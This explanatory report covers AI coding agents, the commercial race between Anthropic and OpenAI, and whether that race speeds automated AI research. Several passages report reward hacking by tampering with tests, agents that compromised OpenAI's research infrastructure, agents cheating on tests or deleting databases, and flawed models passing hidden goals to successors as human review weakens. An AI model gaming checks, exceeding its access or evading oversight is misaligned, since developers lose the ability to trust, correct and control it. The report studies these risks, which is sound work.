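# Competition over AI coding agents and the risks of autonomy and automated AI research

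## Coding agents, AI research and the two risks at issue

A coding agent is an AI model that repeatedly reads files, writes code and runs commands, using the results to choose its next step. Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals sell coding agents to software developers, and this market has become the main commercial contest in AI. The companies also use the same agents in their own work. Building an AI model takes a great deal of programming, so the agents can help build the next ones. Researchers disagree about how much of this work agents can automate, and about whether people will still be able to supervise it if agents do most of it.

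### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs a surrounding program, called a harness, that can open files and run commands. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction, a list of available tools and a note on which folders the agent may change. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. The harness runs any requested command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

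Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A test is a program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. The product's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, lists six likely steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Suppose the errors come from a billing program that charges customers twice on 29 February. The agent finds the function that counts days, changes a line and reruns the tests. The leap-year test now passes, but a test for 31 December has started to fail. The new error message is added to the prompt, and the agent tries a different edit. The developer didn't have to say which file was at fault or how to fix it.

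One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the prompt. When the prompt nears the model's length limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns users that this can drop instructions given early in a session.

An agent's permissions are the files, networks, accounts and commands it may use without asking. Claude Code can run any command its user could run from the same terminal. In manual mode, it asks before every file edit and shell command. Terminal sessions now start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the developer no longer approves each step. Developers can use an undo function to reverse the agent's file edits, but not its actions on remote systems such as databases.

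### Why code suits automated training

Much of the skill in that loop comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. For chatbots, the score usually came from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, replaced that second model with a program that gives a fixed reward if it can verify that the answer is correct and zero otherwise, and called the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

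Code is well suited to this because programmers already write tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple reward function in about two dozen lines of Python. It runs a set of tests on the model's code with a three-second limit and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or time out, so nobody has to read the code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists other automatic checks that can contribute to the reward, including compilation and coverage (how much of a program the tests exercise).

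Because the check takes so little work, training can run at a scale that human graders could not match. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes batches of 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 tasks, with the model working inside a full agent harness. One common training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below it. After rescaling, these differences determine how strongly training reinforces or discourages what the model did. If all 64 attempts pass or all 64 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

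Pass-or-fail scoring also does not measure how an agent reached its result. An attempt that traced the bug to its cause earns the same reward as one that found a fix by chance. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model compare pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result. They gave a bonus for better debugging, but kept it too small to lift a failure above a pass. Two mid-sized open models trained this way improved on standard bug-fixing tests.

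A harder problem is that a test checks only what its author thought to check. *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains agents on AI-written tests, cites earlier work showing that the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports, accepted some incorrect fixes. Training on such tests rewards wrong code and leaves room for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route the designers did not intend, such as tampering with the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using other AI models to vet each training task for flawed tests. One judge looked for tests that required behaviour the written specification did not justify, and another for tests too weak to enforce the specified behaviour.

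The same report shows how closely the product and the research have become linked. The developers used coding agents to turn past changes in software repositories into new tasks for training a coding agent.

### The commercial contest

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. Early coding agents worked in a terminal on one developer's machine. As of late 2026, Claude Code also runs in desktop applications, code editors and the messaging service Slack, and it can pass parts of a job to other agents.

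Most of the revenue from coding agents came in 2026. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion by June, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), a Chinese press report that draws partly on outside estimates. Its lead then began to look less safe. One tracking firm estimated that Claude Code grew by 5.2 percent in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew by 20.8 percent, and that month OpenAI said Codex had 20 million weekly users. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies now take 70 percent of a market that barely existed two years earlier. Price matters as well as skill, and Anthropic advertised in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according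 to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

### What building a model involves

How much this contest matters for AI research depends on how much of that research is coding. The fullest public attempt to categorise the work comes from a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with AI company staff, officials and academics. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), starts from the two main technical jobs at a leading AI company. Research engineers mostly write and run code, while research scientists decide what to try and interpret the results. The table groups the report's examples by part of the work.

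| Part of the work | Mostly coding and engineering | Mostly choosing and judging |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Writing the code for an experiment; watching that the run does not crash | Forming hypotheses; designing experiments; interpreting unexpected results |
| Computing | Finding bugs; making programs run more efficiently | Dividing computing power among research projects |
| Data and tests | Collecting and generating datasets; building simulated environments for training | Designing benchmarks and other measures of capability |

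The columns overlap. Planning a large new software system can take more skill than running a simple experiment, and many people do both kinds of work. Still, the division roughly matches the one between work that a program can check and work that it cannot. A test can show in seconds whether a data pipeline runs without errors, but there is no such test for whether a surprising result deserves three more months of a team's time, and the answer may not be clear until the three months are over. Researchers call the ability to make such decisions well "research taste".

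Work in the left-hand column can still lead directly to better models. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built alone. Toner and colleagues point out that AI companies are unusually well placed to use their own products, because their staff know the models' weaknesses, can choose tasks to suit them, and often get new models before the public does. The companies also tend to build and test their tools on AI research, because it is the work they know best.

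### Assistance, automation and recursive self-improvement

Three terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model on more mathematics would make it better at programming. If she writes the experiment herself and an AI model suggests lines of code or explains an error, that is AI assistance. If she gives the question to an agent, which prepares the data, trains several small models and reports how they compare, that is AI R&D (research and development) automation. Such automation can cover a small share of a company's research or nearly all of it. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI systems choose the question, do the work, judge the answer and build their own successor without human work at any stage.

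The idea behind the last term goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". Definitions of automation vary. Toner and colleagues include any use of AI that speeds up AI research, even a researcher accepting a suggested line of code. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses the word only for the delegation of research work. The narrower sense is the useful one here.

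On that definition, automation is under way but recursive self-improvement has not begun. Agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own progress, likewise says that full self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

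### The two risks

One risk is that capabilities advance faster than safeguards. If research sped up, AI systems would gain dangerous abilities sooner, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The AI Security Institute warns that efforts to measure those abilities and test protections against them might not keep up. For example, if a thorough safety assessment takes three months, a company that produces a major new model every year has time to act on the findings, but one that produces a new model every two months will have replaced the model before the assessment is finished. People outside the companies would see even less, since the gap between the best internal model and the best public one would probably widen.

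The other risk is that people lose the ability to check what AI systems do while those systems build other AI systems. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to fully understand what models produce. With more automation, the research would leave fewer records that people can follow, and competition would give them less time to read those records. Anthropic already faces an early form of this problem because its agents write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A version of Claude now reviews proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase. It may well catch bugs that people miss, but it also means that one AI system is checking another's work on the software that produces both.

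This is more serious than ordinary sloppy engineering because each generation of AI systems shapes the next, and its influence grows as AI does more of the work. A model with a subtle flaw in its goals could pass the flaw on through the data it generates or the tests it writes. Anthropic concedes that the rare misbehaviour in its present models might compound in this way until people lost control of them. Several participants in the 2025 workshop went further and raised the possibility of AI agents using automated research to pursue goals of their own. This is the most speculative part of the case. Even if agents had no such goals, oversight could weaken if there were more code than people could read.

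The two risks usually grow together, but one can grow without the other. A company could weaken its oversight by letting agents write most of its training software without anyone reading it, yet progress no faster than before because it was short of computing power. A company could also speed up sharply while its staff still reviewed every important change, in which case the danger would come mainly from the pace.

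### The question in two parts

Competition over coding agents may shorten the path to automated AI research, because it brings in money and gives companies a reason to improve the same skills that research engineers use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's listing documents as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan. But the companies might have pursued automated research just as hard without a market for coding tools, and better coding may not help much with the items in the right-hand column of the table.

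Competition could make the path to automated AI research more dangerous even without shortening it, for instance by rewarding companies for cutting back human review, giving agents broader permissions or interpreting their own safety thresholds leniently. It could also make the path safer, because customers dislike agents that cheat on tests or delete databases, and a company that fixes such faults to win contracts may end up with a safer research tool.

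There are three competing answers. The first is that competition over coding agents leads quickly to automated AI research, because coding is most of the labour in that research and agents are already taking it over. The second, more sceptical answer is that coding skill alone will not speed up AI progress much, because progress also depends on judgement, data and computing power. The third is that coding agents can improve safety as fast as capability if companies put enough of the agents' labour into testing, monitoring and securing their models.

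## The view that competition over coding leads quickly to automated AI research

People who expect coding agents to lead soon to automated AI research generally argue that most progress in AI comes from engineering and experiments, and that agents already do much of that work. Customers pay for better agents, they say, companies use those agents to build the next model, and any company that stopped would fall behind its rivals. The evidence for some of these steps is much stronger than for others.

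### From Good's argument to the coding market

The argument began with Good (1965), who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good, as quoted by Gizmodo, called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

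Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes people at everything, and he thought that building one would take a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. The argument gives no reason to expect such a machine in any particular decade. The coding version starts from a much less capable machine, because an agent can speed up AI research by writing and running experiments well, even if it is poor at most other things. Companies also have a reason to take each small step, because they can sell a slightly better agent but could not sell a partly built ultraintelligent machine.

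Starting from a less capable system weakens the argument. Good's machine could by definition do all the design work, but a coding agent may leave some of it to people, and progress could then depend on how fast they do it.

### Most progress is incremental

*Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes how the field usually advances. Researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, such as the data or computing power, fix what breaks, and scale it up again. Clark names only two recent ideas that changed the field: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. He calls most of the rest "meat and potatoes" engineering. Much of it is rerunning an experiment with different settings, and software can already search through those.

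A month later Clark and Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on the effects of AI. They argue that research would speed up even if AI never learned to choose good research directions. People would spend their time setting directions, which they put at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and agents would do the rest. The gain depends heavily on the size of that fraction, which neither essay measures. At 8 percent, each researcher could steer about twelve times as much work as before, compared with only two and a half times as much at 40 percent.

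Anthropic calls this acceleration "compounding", but compounding requires people to get faster at choosing directions or later models to take over some of the choosing. Otherwise, with the human share fixed at 8 percent, the gain stops at about twelvefold.

The two essays are also less independent than they look, since they share an author, the same two examples of big ideas and Edison's remark about inspiration and perspiration. And big ideas can still matter a lot when they are rare. Nearly all the incremental work of recent years has built on one of them, the transformer.

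### Agents already do much of the work

Clark's main evidence that agents can take over this engineering is their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a given success rate, here 50 percent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the time horizon rose from about four minutes for the best Claude model of March 2024 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Clark points out that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take only a few hours and so are now within the time horizon of current models.

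Some tests come closer to research. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to get the code behind a published paper running and reproduce the paper's results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In PostTrainBench, an agent has to train a small open model to do better on a given benchmark, which is part of the work of researchers at AI companies. The best agents in April 2026 scored between 25 and 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions that the companies' own researchers had trained.

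So agents have become very good at repeating research and are about halfway to matching experts at one kind of model training. With a 50 percent success rate on long tasks, someone also has to check which attempts failed. Records of actual use are consistent with these results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that its researchers' use of coding agents grew for every type of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. Clark himself concludes that AI can automate vast parts of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety", but that it is still unclear how much of the research it can automate.

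### Coding revenue pays for better agents

Anthropic is the clearest case. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's revenue growth. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that more computing power makes a model more capable and a more capable model brings in more revenue. Anthropic's revenue had risen tenfold a year, from about $100 million in 2023 to about $10 billion in 2025.

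Even so, Anthropic would need years of sales at the current rate to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company earned that revenue in the first half of 2026 and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, but at that rate $269 billion is still four years of sales. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of sales at the same rate.

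Investors have supplied most of the money so far. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand. Coding revenue therefore probably helps research more by persuading investors that customers will eventually cover the costs than by covering them directly.

### Each company is its own first user

Leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped writing code by hand by January 2026, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices customers pay. A bank that buys a better coding agent gets cheaper banking software, while OpenAI, when it builds one, gets a better tool for training the agent's successor.

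This creates a feedback loop, but the loop need not accelerate. Suppose one model makes research 20 percent faster, its successor adds another 10 percent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every model helps build the next, yet research never reaches one and a half times its original speed. Progress takes off only if each generation helps at least as much as the last.

No published research has demonstrated that competition over coding leads quickly to automated AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys studies of systems that modify themselves or automate parts of AI research. Some systems kept useful changes and, in limited settings, got better at producing further changes, but the studies did not establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates. They also don't show what happens inside AI companies, which have far more computing power and publish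 only some of their results.

### Rivals cannot afford to hold back

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing documents as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Customers seem ready to switch. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers a slowdown and attributes partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A company that gave up a faster way of building models could expect to fall behind in the same way. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it, a pattern that *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes.

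But "cannot afford" is too strong for short delays. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Amodei also sees the main pressure as coming from outside the coding market. Asked at Davos why Anthropic didn't simply slow down, he blamed geopolitical adversaries building the same technology, and said he was confident that he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could settle a contest between their own companies. If he is right, the race would continue even without competition for coding customers.

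### Goals and forecasts

OpenAI has the most specific public timetable. In autumn 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says it reached this goal on time. The 2028 system would also work under human supervision, so even complete success would fall short of recursive self-improvement. The company says it does "not yet know" how to get all the way there safely.

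Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, said that the feedback loop of AI helping to build AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from a point where one generation builds the next autonomously. He treated this as a serious possibility and stressed that progress might be slower. At Davos the same month, he estimated that models were six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish. His one-to-two-year range for autonomous AI development runs to January 2028, but its early end looks unlikely because the AI Security Institute found people still setting research priorities and judging results at the end of November.

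Clark puts the chance that a leading model can train its own successor without human involvement at about 60 percent by the end of 2028, and at 30 percent for 2027. His estimate for 2027 is lower because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI had not yet shown in a major way. If no leading model can do this by the end of 2028, he will conclude that present methods have a fundamental deficiency. The Anthropic Institute essay is more guarded, saying that the evidence points towards a future in which AI does most of the development while people still set directions.

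In amended listing documents filed in November 2026, Anthropic said that its next models might soon bring the kind of AI-driven acceleration defined in its safety policy, though no current model had done so, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The company also admitted that it had once failed to notice a large increase in its own research speed while it was happening.

All these people and companies benefit if investors believe that rapid progress is near. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June essay while preparing to go public, and 凤凰网 noted that listing documents serve as promotion as well as disclosure. The November statement is harder to dismiss as advertising, because it appeared among the risk warnings and included an embarrassing admission. Company leaders also don't all agree. Hassabis said at Davos that it is "an unknown" whether the loop can fully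 close.

### What researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked beyond the companies' leaders, interviewing 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models become very good at programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research projects. One company researcher thought a model really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research.

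Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that automation would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

Participants agreed much less about how fast this would happen. Company researchers mostly saw a clear route to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected the first to be harder to automate. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether.

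Researchers at AI companies and in universities may both be biased. Participants said that strong believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that the companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate. They also said that a university researcher who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crank.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, about one in seven. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews show that the worry is common among researchers who already think about the subject, but they are weak evidence of how common it is among AI researchers in general.

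According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. A narrower count in the paper shows less support for this view. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected them to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on circumstances.

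Participants who expected secrecy mostly argued that a company would not want to give its rivals a research tool, or that it would get more from scarce computing power by using it for its own research. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Those who expected public release cited the companies' need for money. A startup founder said that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue to do so.

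There is a tension in the case for rapid automation, because companies must sell better agents to earn revenue from them, but the more useful an agent becomes for research, the more reason a company has to keep it to itself. One participant suggested that a company could keep its largest model and sell smaller ones trained to imitate it. The company would still earn revenue, and outsiders would never see the model doing the research.

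### Would the companies have done it anyway?

The coding market may matter less than this view implies, because the companies wanted to automate AI research before that market was large. The Information described automated research in 2025 as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, which set its two goals before most of the coding revenue arrived. Amodei said at Davos that he had imagined making models good at coding and AI research, then using them to build the next generation. If so, Anthropic's success with coding customers may be more a result of its research plan than a cause of it.

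Investors also fund automated AI research directly. Clark reports that one startup, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $500 million for it, and that another, Mirendil, wants to build systems that excel at AI research. Neither startup depends on first winning the market for coding tools.

This is a good argument that coding customers didn't create the ambition, but a weaker one that they don't affect the speed, since the market can supply money, training environments and data about how people use agents.

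The strongest part of that reply is about money. Anthropic has raised about 280 times as much as Recursive Superintelligence, and paying customers presumably helped to convince its investors. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year and would be half as great without coding customers. Without them, the company would reach any given level of computing power one year later. A year could matter a great deal to people preparing safeguards, but the company would still be moving toward automated AI research.

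The case for training environments is less clear. Companies that sell coding agents have a reason to build many programming tasks with automatic tests, and those tasks also train skills that research engineers use. But a company without customers could build many of the same tasks from public software, and would want to if it aimed to automate research.

Usage data is even harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments from its own researchers' Claude Code sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and asked various models to propose a better next step. These real sessions gave the company a test of research judgement that would be difficult to invent. But Anthropic describes using them to test models, not to train them, and they came from staff rather than customers, so a company could collect such data without selling anything.

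Supporters of the view have not shown how much later automated research would arrive without coding sales, or that customers' data has made any model better at research. Their critics have not shown that investors would have provided nearly as much money without those sales. The startups that aim directly at automated research may eventually provide a comparison. The coding market will look much less important if one of them keeps up despite having far less money and no coding product, and more important if they fall behind or start selling coding agents to pay for their computing.

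## The view that coding skill will not by itself speed up AI progress much

Sceptics accept that coding agents are useful and that AI companies rely on them, but doubt that the agents will make AI itself improve much faster. Building a better model also takes computing power, good decisions about what to try, people to check the work, and progress on tasks that no program can score. A company whose agents write ten times as much code may spend longer waiting for chips and for its senior researchers. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs and that self-improvement is real, but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

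This view comes partly from a wider argument about technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the idea that it is something like a separate species. In slides for the same project, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the later stages in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. A model's test scores therefore don't show whether a product that uses it will be useful. This argument is weaker for AI companies than for banks or hospitals, because AI companies are unusually well placed to use their own products. So sceptics also need reasons that apply to AI research itself.

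Participants in the Georgetown workshop of July 2025 gave several reasons for this view. Toner and colleagues describe three ways in which automating AI research might speed up progress less than expected. In a "fizzle", agents take over more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little improvement to drive the next. Under "Amdahl's law", agents do the coding and run the experiments, but progress is limited by the tasks they can't do. In an "expanding pie", new kinds of work that only people can do keep emerging. Toner and colleagues adapted the last two from Kapoor.

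### How the slow parts limit the whole

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a system. If a share *s* of the work runs *k* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent coding, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 50 days of other work and 5 days of coding, so it runs about 1.8 times faster. If coding had taken 90 of the 100 days, the project would now take 19 days and run about 5.3 times faster.

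If coding is half the work of AI research, even instant coding could only double the speed of research. A company that already codes ten times faster than before has most of that gain, so an even better coding agent would speed up its research only a little.

The best reply is that *s* rises as agents improve. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), every advance in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 5.3, even if the agents work no faster. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, so it leaves out the benefit of trying experiments that once took too much effort but become practical when code takes less effort to write.

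Believers in the expanding pie expect new human tasks to replace the ones that agents take over. Toner and colleagues point out that research could move very rapidly even then, with people still at the centre. The expanding pie view therefore offers more reassurance about human control than about the speed of AI progress.

### Computing power for experiments

An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may then need thousands of chips for a week. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, and 10 percent went to final training runs.

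The history of AI gives the sceptics some support. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that researchers had many of the basic ideas of AI in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the resources to carry them out. Some ideas also show their value only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. The transformer was 6 times as efficient with about 10^15 arithmetic operations of training and 28 times as efficient with 10^17, so a researcher who could run only the smaller test would have badly underrated it.

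How much this matters depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In their main model, labour and computing power replace each other easily. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, the elasticity fell to about zero. At zero, the two inputs have to grow together, so ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips would add almost nothing. Data on research computing and wages are scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

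*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in computing power drives progress in algorithms, which rules out an explosion from software alone. Its model shows what follows if the sceptics are right about computing power, but it is not evidence for their view because it assumes that view from the start.

One reply to the sceptics is that many useful ideas work at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested algorithms on small language models and found that several important ones, including a faster way to calculate attention (the transformer's central operation), helped even with very little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many ideas that need large scale because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have looked for different ideas.

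The supply of chips is also far from fixed. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even if the sceptics are right, the coding market could speed up research by helping to pay for experiments.

More chips would not remove every delay, since some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this dependence may matter much more if AI labour grows very quickly. The essay also concedes that people have usually found ways to divide up research fast enough, citing Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents as a recent example.

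### Research taste

If chips are scarce, a company's choice of experiments matters a great deal. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in twenty of an agent's. The agent then needs four times as many experiments for each success. Making code cheaper to write doesn't help much, because each failed experiment uses computing power whoever wrote the code.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. The company has a commercial reason to play down such gaps, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

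Those who expect rapid automation reply that research taste is a skill like any other, and that models may learn it from records of past experiments. Newer models score better on Anthropic's tests of research judgement. People could also keep choosing the main research directions while agents do the rest.

Toner and colleagues warn that outsiders may get little notice if AI systems are about to overcome this limit. At the time of the workshop, they knew of no benchmarks that measured how well AI systems come up with research ideas or set a research strategy. They thought evidence of progress on those tasks might not appear until shortly before full automation.

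### Human review

People have to check what agents produce, and they read no faster than before. Suppose a change to a company's training software takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. If an agent writes it ten times faster, the whole job falls from 10 hours to 2.8, about 3.6 times faster. But the reviewer may now need four hours, because nobody on the team wrote the code or knows why it was written that way. The whole job then takes 4.8 hours, which is only about twice as fast as before.

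Automated tests and AI reviewers can take over some of the checking, as they already do at Anthropic. People could then read only the riskiest changes.

This is a good reply about speed, but it makes the safety problem worse. A company can't get more chips or give its agents better taste simply by deciding to, but it can stop human review that way. In the example, dropping review would cut the job to 48 minutes, more than twelve times faster than before agents. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as rapidly as they can. Human review is therefore a weak reason to expect slow progress, unless companies have some other reason to keep it.

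### Tasks without checkable answers

Some workshop participants argued that the tasks agents have taken over so far, such as coding, are unusually easy to describe and assess. If so, fast progress on them only brings researchers sooner to the tasks that are hard to describe and assess. Toner and colleagues call these tasks "messy", meaning that the instructions are vague, the work depends on a lot of context or on other people, and success is hard to measure.

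Cunningham and colleagues explain how this could produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, for example in making a trained model run efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of model. Suppose the low-level programs that run a model's calculations use half of the chips' capacity. An agent could quickly improve them, but even a perfect agent could only double their efficiency. Progress would then slow again unless agents also got better at the harder work.

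Agents might also improve AI at some things without improving it at others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone. METR's assessment of OpenAI, summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), hints at such a gap. According to the assessment, the company's models got better at predicting text much faster in 2026 than before, but measures of their overall capability did not rise correspondingly faster.

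Data may be another obstacle, because a new practical skill can require examples that nobody has collected. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what AI companies use, and they did not study reinforcement learning.

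However, this result does not clearly support the sceptics' view. Filtering text and building datasets is largely programming, so coding agents can do much of it. Programs can also check the results of much AI research, for example by measuring how well a newly trained model predicts text or scores on a benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues allow that agents working on narrow goals might discover something with broad effects, such as a method that lets models learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

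### When better software speeds up research

The speed-up formula covers a single improvement and leaves out the feedback loop between better AI and faster research. Economists describe that loop with a model of two quantities. *A* is the level of software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and *E* is the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of software is

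*A*^(−*β*) · *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, which is good reason to expect *β* to be above zero.

Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to *A* because better software gets more work out of the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so it rises over time if *λ*/*β* is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the added research effort isn't enough to make up for this, so the growth rate falls toward zero.

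Now suppose research also needs chips for experiments, so that *E* = *A*^*α* · *C*^(1−*α*), where *C* is computing power and *α* is the weight of research labour. If *C* is fixed, the growth rate varies with *A*^(*αλ*−*β*), and growth accelerates only if *αλ*/*β* is above 1.

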